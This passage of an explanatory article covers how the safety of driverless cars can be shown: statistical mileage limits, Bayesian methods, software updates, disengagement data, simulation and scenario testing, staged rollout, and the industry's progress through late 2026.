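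Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly. That rate also changes over time, with US deaths per 100 million miles falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A regulator could ask for less, such as proof that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers, which takes fewer miles if the car is in fact better.

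### What a large fleet changes

In 2016, driving 275 million miles without a human driver looked impossible. Waymo had driven 170.7 million by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how to price insurance for self-driving cars. At 4 million miles a week, it would have reached 275 million around the middle of 2026.

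The cars could drive that far only because regulators had already let them carry the public. The test was supposed to come before release but took place afterward, so passengers and other road users bore the risk. If the cars had been exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would have died by the end of the test.

A large fleet exposes a very dangerous car quickly. At ten times the human death rate, the first death would come after about 9 million miles on average, or a little over two weeks. A car 50% more dangerous than human drivers is much harder to spot. In six months it would cause 1.7 deaths on average, compared with 1.1 for human drivers, a difference too small to detect.

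Miles with a test driver aboard don't solve the problem, because the driver catches some of the errors. Standards writers haven't solved it either. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the draft of an international standard for automated driving suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as today's Level 2 systems. But if engineers calculate the distance for higher levels as they do for Level 2, the result is farther than any company could drive. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed methods for reducing the mileage and found that all had gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

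### Why testing cannot prove ultra-low failure rates in advance

Butler and Finelli reached the general result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), long before driverless taxis existed. They used the word "ultrareliability" for fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Human driving, at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, is just outside that range, and a car ten times as safe would be inside it.

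Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

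Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

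Frequent faults show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in tests of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

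Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future for someone with no other information:

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. No statistical method can overcome this limit, because there is too little evidence.

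Some industries have adapted to this limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Plants that need more safety than that must get it from separate protection systems. Aviation authorities did not trust any estimate of software's failure rate, so they judged software by how its makers developed and checked it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial control standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

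### How much prior evidence can save

The zero-failure test leaves out everything a company knew about its car before testing began. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, such as evidence from design reviews, component tests and simulation. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems, which statisticians call a prior, and then updates those probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

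Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only a degree of confidence, θ, that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of ε. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the car. If nobody has died, that prior gives a probability θ that the car's failure rate is exactly ε and a probability 1 − θ that it is just above p, the limit the company has to prove, where a bad car is hardest to detect.

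Each death-free mile then favours the good car slightly, because a bad car would have been a little more likely to kill someone:

odds that the car is good = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

miles needed = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the limit p at the human death rate and the goal ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage at a starting confidence of about 50%. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no driving.

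The reduction in test driving depends entirely on how well the company can justify its starting confidence. Being 90% confident that an untested car is a hundred times as safe as human drivers is a strong claim. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for estimating a new project's chance of success from the record of the development method behind it. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight comparable successes and no failures, and no company has eight earlier driverless cars that it knows to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers.

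Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising basis for starting confidence: a separate safety system, simple enough to verify by conventional methods, that might only bring the car to a safe stop. Such a system could justify confidence, but only about errors that are flagged in time. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the expensive analyses used to show that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong. An assessor should therefore calculate the required mileage for several levels of starting confidence, to see how much the safety case depends on it.

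By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the requirement for the 90%-confident assessor from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times the 435 million that the ordinary test requires. The assessor never said how far below the goal a good car's rate might be, so after a death the least favourable prior treats a good car as almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad.

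### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that risk per mile is constant and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, though neither assumption is quite true in practice.

A car's risk changes with the seasons, traffic and how road crews place cones. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without snow, those miles don't show how safely it drives in snow, even if the statistical limit on its failure rate looks tight.

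Failures can also come in clusters, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Suppose that each time a shared fault is triggered, it kills three people in different cars before the company can react. If all deaths came in such threes, a fleet with the human death rate would average one cluster per 275 million miles instead of three separate deaths. Its chance of driving that far without a death would be 37%, not 5%, and reaching 95% confidence would take about 825 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, and they left correlated failures for later work.

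The miles must also come from the roads where the car will operate. If only 5% of the 275 million miles were on freeways, the fleet has 13.75 million freeway miles, enough to show only that its freeway death rate is below about 20 times the human average. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) simulated intersections and the roads between them separately, at high and low speeds, and found that a car's safety can vary between such conditions even within one operational design domain. The assessor therefore needs a separate calculation for each important type of road.

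### Why an update weakens the old evidence

Driverless-car companies change their software often, and Jang describes each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. He studied 116 million Waymo miles in four metropolitan areas. More than 90% of the miles came from three of the areas, and within each area the miles were spread thinly over software versions and quarters of the year.

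Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a major update every three months, so each version covers 52 million miles. If nobody dies, that shows only that the version's death rate is below about five times the human rate. The fleet would have to drive 21 million miles a week to prove each version no worse than human drivers before the next one arrived.

Adding together the miles driven by every version gives a much longer distance, but it assumes that the latest version is at least as good as the earlier ones. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can raise the failure rate, and that in some large, old systems a new fix became as likely to do harm as good. If a company wants to leave a fatal crash out of its count because it has removed the cause, it would have to explain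 why the miles before the repair still count, since the repaired software is a new version.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving an update requires. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to satisfy the 90%-confident assessor. How far the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

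| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles of driving. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal but has not expressed such strong confidence in the new one, which is why the last figure looks odd beside the 69 million miles the old version originally needed. With 80% confidence, more driving with the old version helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, a longer clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse.

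The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, except that the assessor's confidence is now about the roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that also use driving from before a change to support claims about the car after it, including one for when there is little new driving data.

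An assessor can still count the old miles after some small corrections. If an update changes only how the car chooses a parking place, the assessor may have good reason to be nearly certain that the car drives no worse on freeways. A retrained perception system could affect every mile, so claiming 99% confidence that the car drives no worse would need much stronger support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing, because a new version is not always more reliable than the last.

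### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

A disengagement occurs when the test driver takes over or the system ends automated driving during a road test. Companies have had to report disengagements to California's DMV. They happen far more often than serious crashes, so it is tempting to use them to measure safety.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to predict future ones. These predictions help a company plan its tests, but in their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

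The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the software. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses dangers that happen to pass without a crash, so no disengagement is recorded. Suppose two teams each drive a million miles with identical software that would cause ten crashes if nobody intervened. One team takes over 1,000 times and prevents all ten. The other takes over 100 times and prevents eight. The second team's car looks ten times better by disengagement rate, even though it ran the same software and had two crashes.

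A company can lower its count of driver interventions by telling drivers to intervene less or by sending its cars to easier roads. The count can also fall because drivers watch less closely as the software improves. Even a steady decline over several years gives little assurance about the newest version, because if the latest update made the car more dangerous, extrapolating the trend would still predict an improvement until new failures showed otherwise.

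Individual disengagements are still worth studying because some are near misses. Engineers can work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, and count only the cases that would have ended in a collision.

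## Testing rare situations without waiting for them

Developers can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. They replay test drives in a simulator to work out what the car would have done if its test driver hadn't taken over. They also rebuild situations from records of human crashes, stage dangerous situations on closed tracks, and simulate traffic in which other drivers make far more mistakes than usual.

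### From recorded drives to staged ones

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes an event in which a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign and the simulated Waymo braked hard, slowing from 44 mph to 31 mph. Developers also replay old drives with new software to check whether an update has broken anything.

However, the other road users in a recording can't react to the new software. If it brakes where the old software didn't, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. Engineers can have a simulated driver control that car instead, but then the result depends on how realistic the driver is. Scenes reconstructed from a recording also break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route (Waymo, 2026).

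One company's recordings contain few serious crashes, so developers also study the crashes of human drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company did this. Waymo used national crash databases to check that its list of conflicts covered every known type of crash. Those databases contain little about the seconds before impact, so Waymo took speeds and decelerations from studies that had put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars.

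Expanding to a new city requires new test scenarios. When Waymo was preparing to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco, its test cars were 50 times as likely to meet crowds of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooters and skateboards passing fast and close were 17 times as common in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd or a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk.

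The team staged many of these scenes on a closed track. Drivers rehearsed them one vehicle at a time, and dummies stood in for pedestrians who would have been in danger. The team recorded the sensor data, then moved the other vehicle closer or made it faster in simulation, which kept the noise of real sensors without putting a driver at risk. Some scenes were too fast for a track or needed something it lacked, such as a tram, so the team simulated the sensor data as well.

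### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a collision in one of these scenarios doesn't prove that the software drove badly. Waymo therefore runs the same scenario with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger. The model's reaction time comes from data on real drivers. It can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo counts whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose. In reconstructions of fatal crashes started by another road user, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

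For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and likely serious injuries, so a good result with cars pulling out of driveways could not make up for a bad one with pedestrians.

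The software passed, but Waymo sets the standard itself by choosing how fast the model driver reacts. It chose a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

Interpreting the results also takes judgement. One new version of the software braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian than the previous version, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions in that group of tests. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no change, since the group still met the standard. That may have been right, but a reviewer should ask to see the reasoning whenever a company accepts a higher collision count.

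The test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so a car with a perfect score could still cause problems of its own, such as by driving into a closed lane. The test also lacks data on how often each scenario happens, so it cannot produce a crash rate.

### Making dangerous events frequent

A method called importance sampling can estimate a crash rate from simulated traffic. Suppose another driver cuts dangerously in front of the car once per 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 100 cut-ins. The tester doesn't know the resulting crash rate, which is one per 10 million miles. A million simulated miles of ordinary traffic would contain about ten cut-ins and probably no crash.

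The tester now makes cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent. The same million miles contain 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Since cut-ins were 1,000 times too common, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash:

100 crashes × 1/1,000 ÷ 1 million miles = 0.1 crashes per million miles

This gives the correct rate of one crash per 10 million miles. With 100 crashes, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. It would take a billion miles of ordinary simulated traffic to reach the same precision.

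In general, each crash gets a weight:

weight = probability of the events in ordinary traffic ÷ their probability in the test

If a crash requires both a cut-in that the tester made 1,000 times as likely and a sudden stop that the tester made 50 times as likely, its weight is 1/50,000.

A busy road has too many vehicles and moments for anyone to choose by hand which events to make more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. The simulated traffic behaved like recorded human traffic, except that a selected vehicle sometimes made a dangerous move. Ordinary training fails at this task because most moments are uneventful, so the researchers discarded those moments, more than 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

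They first tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of runs fell by less than a factor of 20,000 because the crashes had unequal weights, so a few heavily weighted ones could shift the total. They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other each replaced more than 20 million.

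Feng and colleagues reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At the low end of that range, the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation would fall to 275,000, though these would be simulated miles.

They call the method unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, though a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the car in the example also hits fallen ladders once per 10 million miles, and the tester hasn't made ladders more frequent. The true rate is now 0.2 crashes per million miles. About nine in ten tests of a million miles will contain no ladder crash and give an estimate of 0.1, half the true rate. Most of the others will contain one, which counts as a whole crash, and give 1.1. A company that runs the test once will therefore probably conclude that its car is twice as safe as it is.

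### The October 2026 assessment

Some of the same researchers have since designed an assessment that an outside body could run without knowing how a car's software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving exam, puts the car through a set of known situations at several levels of difficulty. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into random traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

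*Part II* (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software popular with researchers. The exam covered 14 situations. For cut-ins, the paper took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with human drivers. It left out trivial and impossible cases and ran the remaining 36 three times each, and a single collision meant failure.

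| Situation | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 71% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turning left | 56% | Fail |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Making a right turn | 32% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turning right | 3% | Fail |
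| Making an unprotected left turn | 3% | Fail |
| Cut-ins; following a vehicle; a vehicle drifting over from the next lane; pedestrians on a crosswalk; a partly blocked lane; traffic lights | 0% in each | Pass |

Autoware therefore passed six of the 14. Its left-turn failures show why the number of runs matters, because a tester who tried only ten of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing no collision. Passing also did not always mean driving well. The software overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and needlessly hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

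In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The random traffic also exposed faults. The car got stuck in a small roundabout if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also kept going when it had the right of way, even if an aggressive driver clearly wasn't going to stop.

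These results show that the assessment can identify a bad driving system and help its developers improve it. They don't measure how safe commercial driverless taxis are, since Autoware may well drive worse. The researchers also gave the software the true position of every object, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases the team tried, five with a car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The team meant this only as a demonstration. Even if the ten cases were chosen at random, a car that fails one case in four would pass them all about 6% of the time.

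### Dangers that the simulator leaves out

The main objection to simulation is that it includes only the dangers its makers thought of or sampled. If a simulator contains no ladders, every test of the car in the earlier example will give an estimate of 0.1 crashes per million miles, and more simulation will make that wrong estimate look more precise. Multiplying the frequency of dangerous events by 1,000 doesn't help with an event that never occurs in the simulator. A simulator can also include a danger but get its frequency wrong. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cut-ins will be half the true rate.

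One way to test rare situations is to simulate scenes that no test car has encountered. Waymo's World Model, a simulator announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the simulator produces matching camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

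This widens the range of dangers that can be tested, but someone still has to think of asking for them. Testers also need to know how often cars meet elephants to decide how much weight to give a simulated crash with one, and a convincing video doesn't show that. If the generated lidar makes an animal easier to detect than a real one, the car can pass a test it should fail. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data. Some Waymo recalls have also involved situations far more common than meeting an elephant, such as stopped school buses and construction zones.

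Software can also search for situations in which the car crashes. This can find combinations that nobody imagined, but some of the crashes will be unavoidable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "false rejection" for when a car fails a test that it could not physically have passed, and "false acceptance" for when a car passes a test that is too easy to distinguish good driving from luck. For example, a car that drives through a green light may have seen the light or ignored it.

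Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to cause only crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. Such crashes count against the self-driving software. Of the resulting crashes, 88.7% were avoidable according to the driver model in a UN regulation, about twice the share for the best rival method. The share was 79.7% and 97.1% under two other models of a careful driver, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three. When Xiao and colleagues moved the same traffic to German roundabouts, the share under the UN model fell to 57.5%.

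Even in a situation that the simulator includes, a car can pass two tests and fail in a case between them. Nobody can test every speed and distance, so testers assume that a car that handles one cut-in will handle similar or easier ones. Liu and colleagues rely on this assumption when they certify a competency, and in their cut-in example they set the chance of an undetected failure near a passed case to zero. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that the assumption did not hold for most of them. A car may brake for a close vehicle but try to squeeze past one slightly farther away, and crash. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees about such systems.

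### How well simulation predicts the road

A developer can measure some of these gaps by comparing its scenarios with new events on the road. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over. Their scenario set did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. The team then added scenarios for the missing events. The share of the next few hundred events that the expanded set misses will show whether it is nearly complete, so an assessor should ask for that share each time.

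The simulator's physics and sensors need a separate check. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. Its standard requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, so that the simulator doesn't underestimate them. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator meets this standard. But because the car may hit something on the track, the team uses only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so the check provides much weaker evidence about high-speed collisions between vehicles.

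They also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. That shows the simulator is consistent, but its results could still be wrong in the same way every time.

Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, according to police data. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers made various mistakes until the pattern of crashes resembled the real one. A stronger test would be to tune the traffic on one city's crashes and predict another's. The researchers name the gap between simulation and reality, both for sensors and for the behaviour of other drivers, as one of the biggest remaining problems.

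None of these checks compares a crash rate predicted before release with the same software's later crash rate on public roads. A company with a large fleet could make that comparison for minor crashes within weeks. If its simulator predicted one crash per million miles and the cars had three, the assessor should distrust the simulator's prediction for deaths too. A correct prediction for minor crashes would be encouraging, but fatal crashes may have different causes.

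### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since every method leaves something out, a developer has to combine several. A safety case combines them by dividing a claim about safety into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, lists the hazards and common mistakes that a case should address. It calls for an independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal a false claim. It sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe particular tests, so complying with it doesn't guarantee a known level of safety.

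Suppose a developer claims that its car handles cut-ins on city streets at least as well as an attentive human. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| What has to be true | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios represent the cut-ins on these streets | Crash records and recent test drives | New drives keep revealing unfamiliar cut-ins |
| The software does at least as well as the model driver | Results of the scenario test | The model driver reacts too slowly |
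| The simulator behaves like the real car | The same scenarios on a track | The track tests included no fast vehicles |
| The cars run the software that the developer tested | Version records | An update arrived after the test |

The claim holds only if all four statements are true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only about 81% sure of the whole claim. More tests in the same simulator would strengthen the evidence for the second statement but not the third.

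*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes a combination of methods. The comparison with a model driver is one of several kinds of scenario test, and other methods cover what it omits. For example, Waymo uses hazard analysis and hardware tests to address failed sensors, and replays large amounts of recorded driving to look for unexpected failures. It starts in a small area under limited conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. Liu and colleagues object that companies, including Waymo, publish too little about their test procedures for outsiders to evaluate them.

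A good safety case can justify a small release under stated conditions, with a plan for detecting mistakes in the argument. It can't establish a death rate before release, because the scenario tests don't measure how often those scenarios occur on the road, and the simulated crash rates depend on assumptions that only road data can confirm.

### How a reviewer looks for gaps

A reviewer can list the situations that the operational design domain permits and ask which test covers each one. Waymo's comparison with the model driver, for example, leaves out failed sensors, conflicts that the car itself starts, and secondary crashes, such as when the car swerves to avoid one vehicle and a third vehicle hits it. Other tests have to cover these. If nobody can name a test for a lane closed by cones, the safety case has a gap, however many scenarios the developer has run.

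Technical settings can also hide gaps in the test. Waymo's simulator gives each part of the software a fixed processing delay, long enough to cover 95% of the delays measured on real cars. The scenario test therefore leaves out the slowest 5%, even though a slow computation could matter a great deal in an emergency. The reviewer could ask for the hardest scenarios to be rerun with longer delays, and for all the results to be redone with a faster-reacting model driver.

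Developers also improve their software until it passes the scenarios they know, so a pass becomes less informative over time. An independent tester can keep some scenarios secret or generate random traffic for each test, as Liu and colleagues did.

The reviewer can also check the tests against past failures. The reviewer picks several faults that appeared only after release and runs the faulty software through the scenarios and simulator as they were just before each fault appeared. If the tests miss most of these faults, the developer needs better tests before a clean result can be strong evidence of safety.

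## Releasing in stages, and why self-driving cars took so long

Tests before release can justify putting a few cars on a few roads. The rest of the evidence has to come from driving on those roads, where errors can injure people. A staged release exposes fewer people to each error while the company is still looking for errors.

### One condition at a time

The company starts with a narrow operational design domain, such as one district in dry weather at up to 35 mph, and puts a safety driver in each car. When the results are good enough, it removes the safety driver on the same streets. It adds rain, faster roads and other cities only after that, preferably one at a time. If it adds freeways and a new camera in the same week and the cars begin to brake unnecessarily, its engineers won't know which change caused it.

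The company and the regulator should agree before each step what the cars have to show and what would send them back. A company that waits until after a bad month to decide what counts as bad will be tempted to blame chance. A plan might look like this:

| Step | What the company must show first | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a few streets with a safety driver | The software passes its simulator and track tests, and drivers catch seeded errors in time | A driver misses an error that could have injured someone |
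| Remove the driver on the same streets | Few of the drivers' interventions prevented a crash, and the car stops safely if it loses its connection | A car injures someone through its own fault, or a fallback fails dangerously |
| Add a condition, such as freeways | With a driver aboard, the cars have met the hazards of that condition often enough | Errors in that condition exceed the agreed limit |
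| Add many more cars | Remote staff can answer hundreds of requests at once | Cars wait longer for an answer than the agreed limit |

A company can return to an earlier stage without ending its service. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that when Waymo took its service off the freeways in November 2026, it kept running on surface streets and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

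### How far to widen a release

The zero-failure test gives a rough limit on the size of each step. After n miles without a failure, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 ÷ n. A regulator can decide how many failures it would risk in the next stage if the rate really were that high:

largest next stage, in miles = failures risked × miles without a failure ÷ 3

After 3 million miles without a death, a regulator willing to risk one death could allow another million miles. A regulator willing to risk three deaths at each stage could let the fleet double its total mileage each time, and eight doublings would take it from 1 million miles to 256 million. A good car should cause far fewer deaths. One as safe as human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths in its second million miles.

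The count of miles restarts with each new condition. Before a fleet's first freeway mile, n is zero, so the rule allows no driverless freeway miles. The company has to start with safety drivers or rely on simulation and track tests to justify a small first driverless release.

The plan also needs a numerical trigger for returning to an earlier stage. Suppose the limit is one wrong entry into a closed lane per million freeway miles, and the fleet drives a million freeway miles a month. If entries are independent, a fleet exactly at the limit would have four or more in about 2% of months, and a fleet with five times that rate would have four or more in 73% of months. Returning to the earlier stage after four entries in a month would therefore usually catch a fleet that bad within a month and seldom send back an acceptable one. The plan also has to specify whether three cars entering the same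 closure count as one entry or three, because those entries probably share a cause.

### The forecasts and the first driverless rides

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012, its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who then led the project, said in 2015 that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was working to make sure his son wouldn't need one. Ford promised a driverless car for taxi services by 2021, and General Motors planned a large city service for 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

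Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Driverless taxis existed by 2020, as forecast, but hardly anyone could ride in one. Waymo didn't pass one million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) until January 2023.

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports no injuries, two crashes serious enough for a federal crash database, and 18 minor contacts. The company presented the results as further evidence that its cars reduce injuries and deaths. With no injuries in a million miles, the injury rate was probably below 3 per million miles, slightly less than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes. But the same calculation for deaths gives an upper limit about 275 times the human rate, so the million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths.

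Some competitors gave up. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, and Ford moved its spending to driver assistance. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

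### The rollout by late 2026

Waymo expanded its service around San Francisco in steps. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, it began moving down the Peninsula in August 2024, reached Mountain View in June 2025 and announced service to San Jose that November. On November 12, 2025, it began freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with riders who had opted in to new features. The cars would generally stay at or below 65 mph and might take surface streets in heavy rain.

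Baron gives Waymo's total at that time as about 100 million driverless miles, which means it had doubled about every five months since January 2023. Waymo may not have used anything like the rule above, but its mileage grew roughly as the rule would allow if a regulator were willing to risk three deaths per stage.

The company then expanded much faster, from five metropolitan areas in November 2025 to 15 a year later. In September 2026, it gradually admitted riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

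Waymo reveals little about the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown totaling more than 3,600 cars at the start of September 2026. San Francisco had over 1,200, while Denver and San Antonio had only dozens each.

Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September.

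Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. On September 3, 2026, it started commercial service there with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla certified the car as meeting all federal safety standards and plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the basis for that certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. A safety driver can't take over a car that has no wheel or brake pedal, so Tesla has to test new conditions in another model or fit temporary controls.

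Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. It opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began admitting riders from a waiting list in San Francisco two months later. Zoox originally certified its own vehicle too, but after an NHTSA investigation it obtained a federal exemption for demonstration rides.

### California's permits

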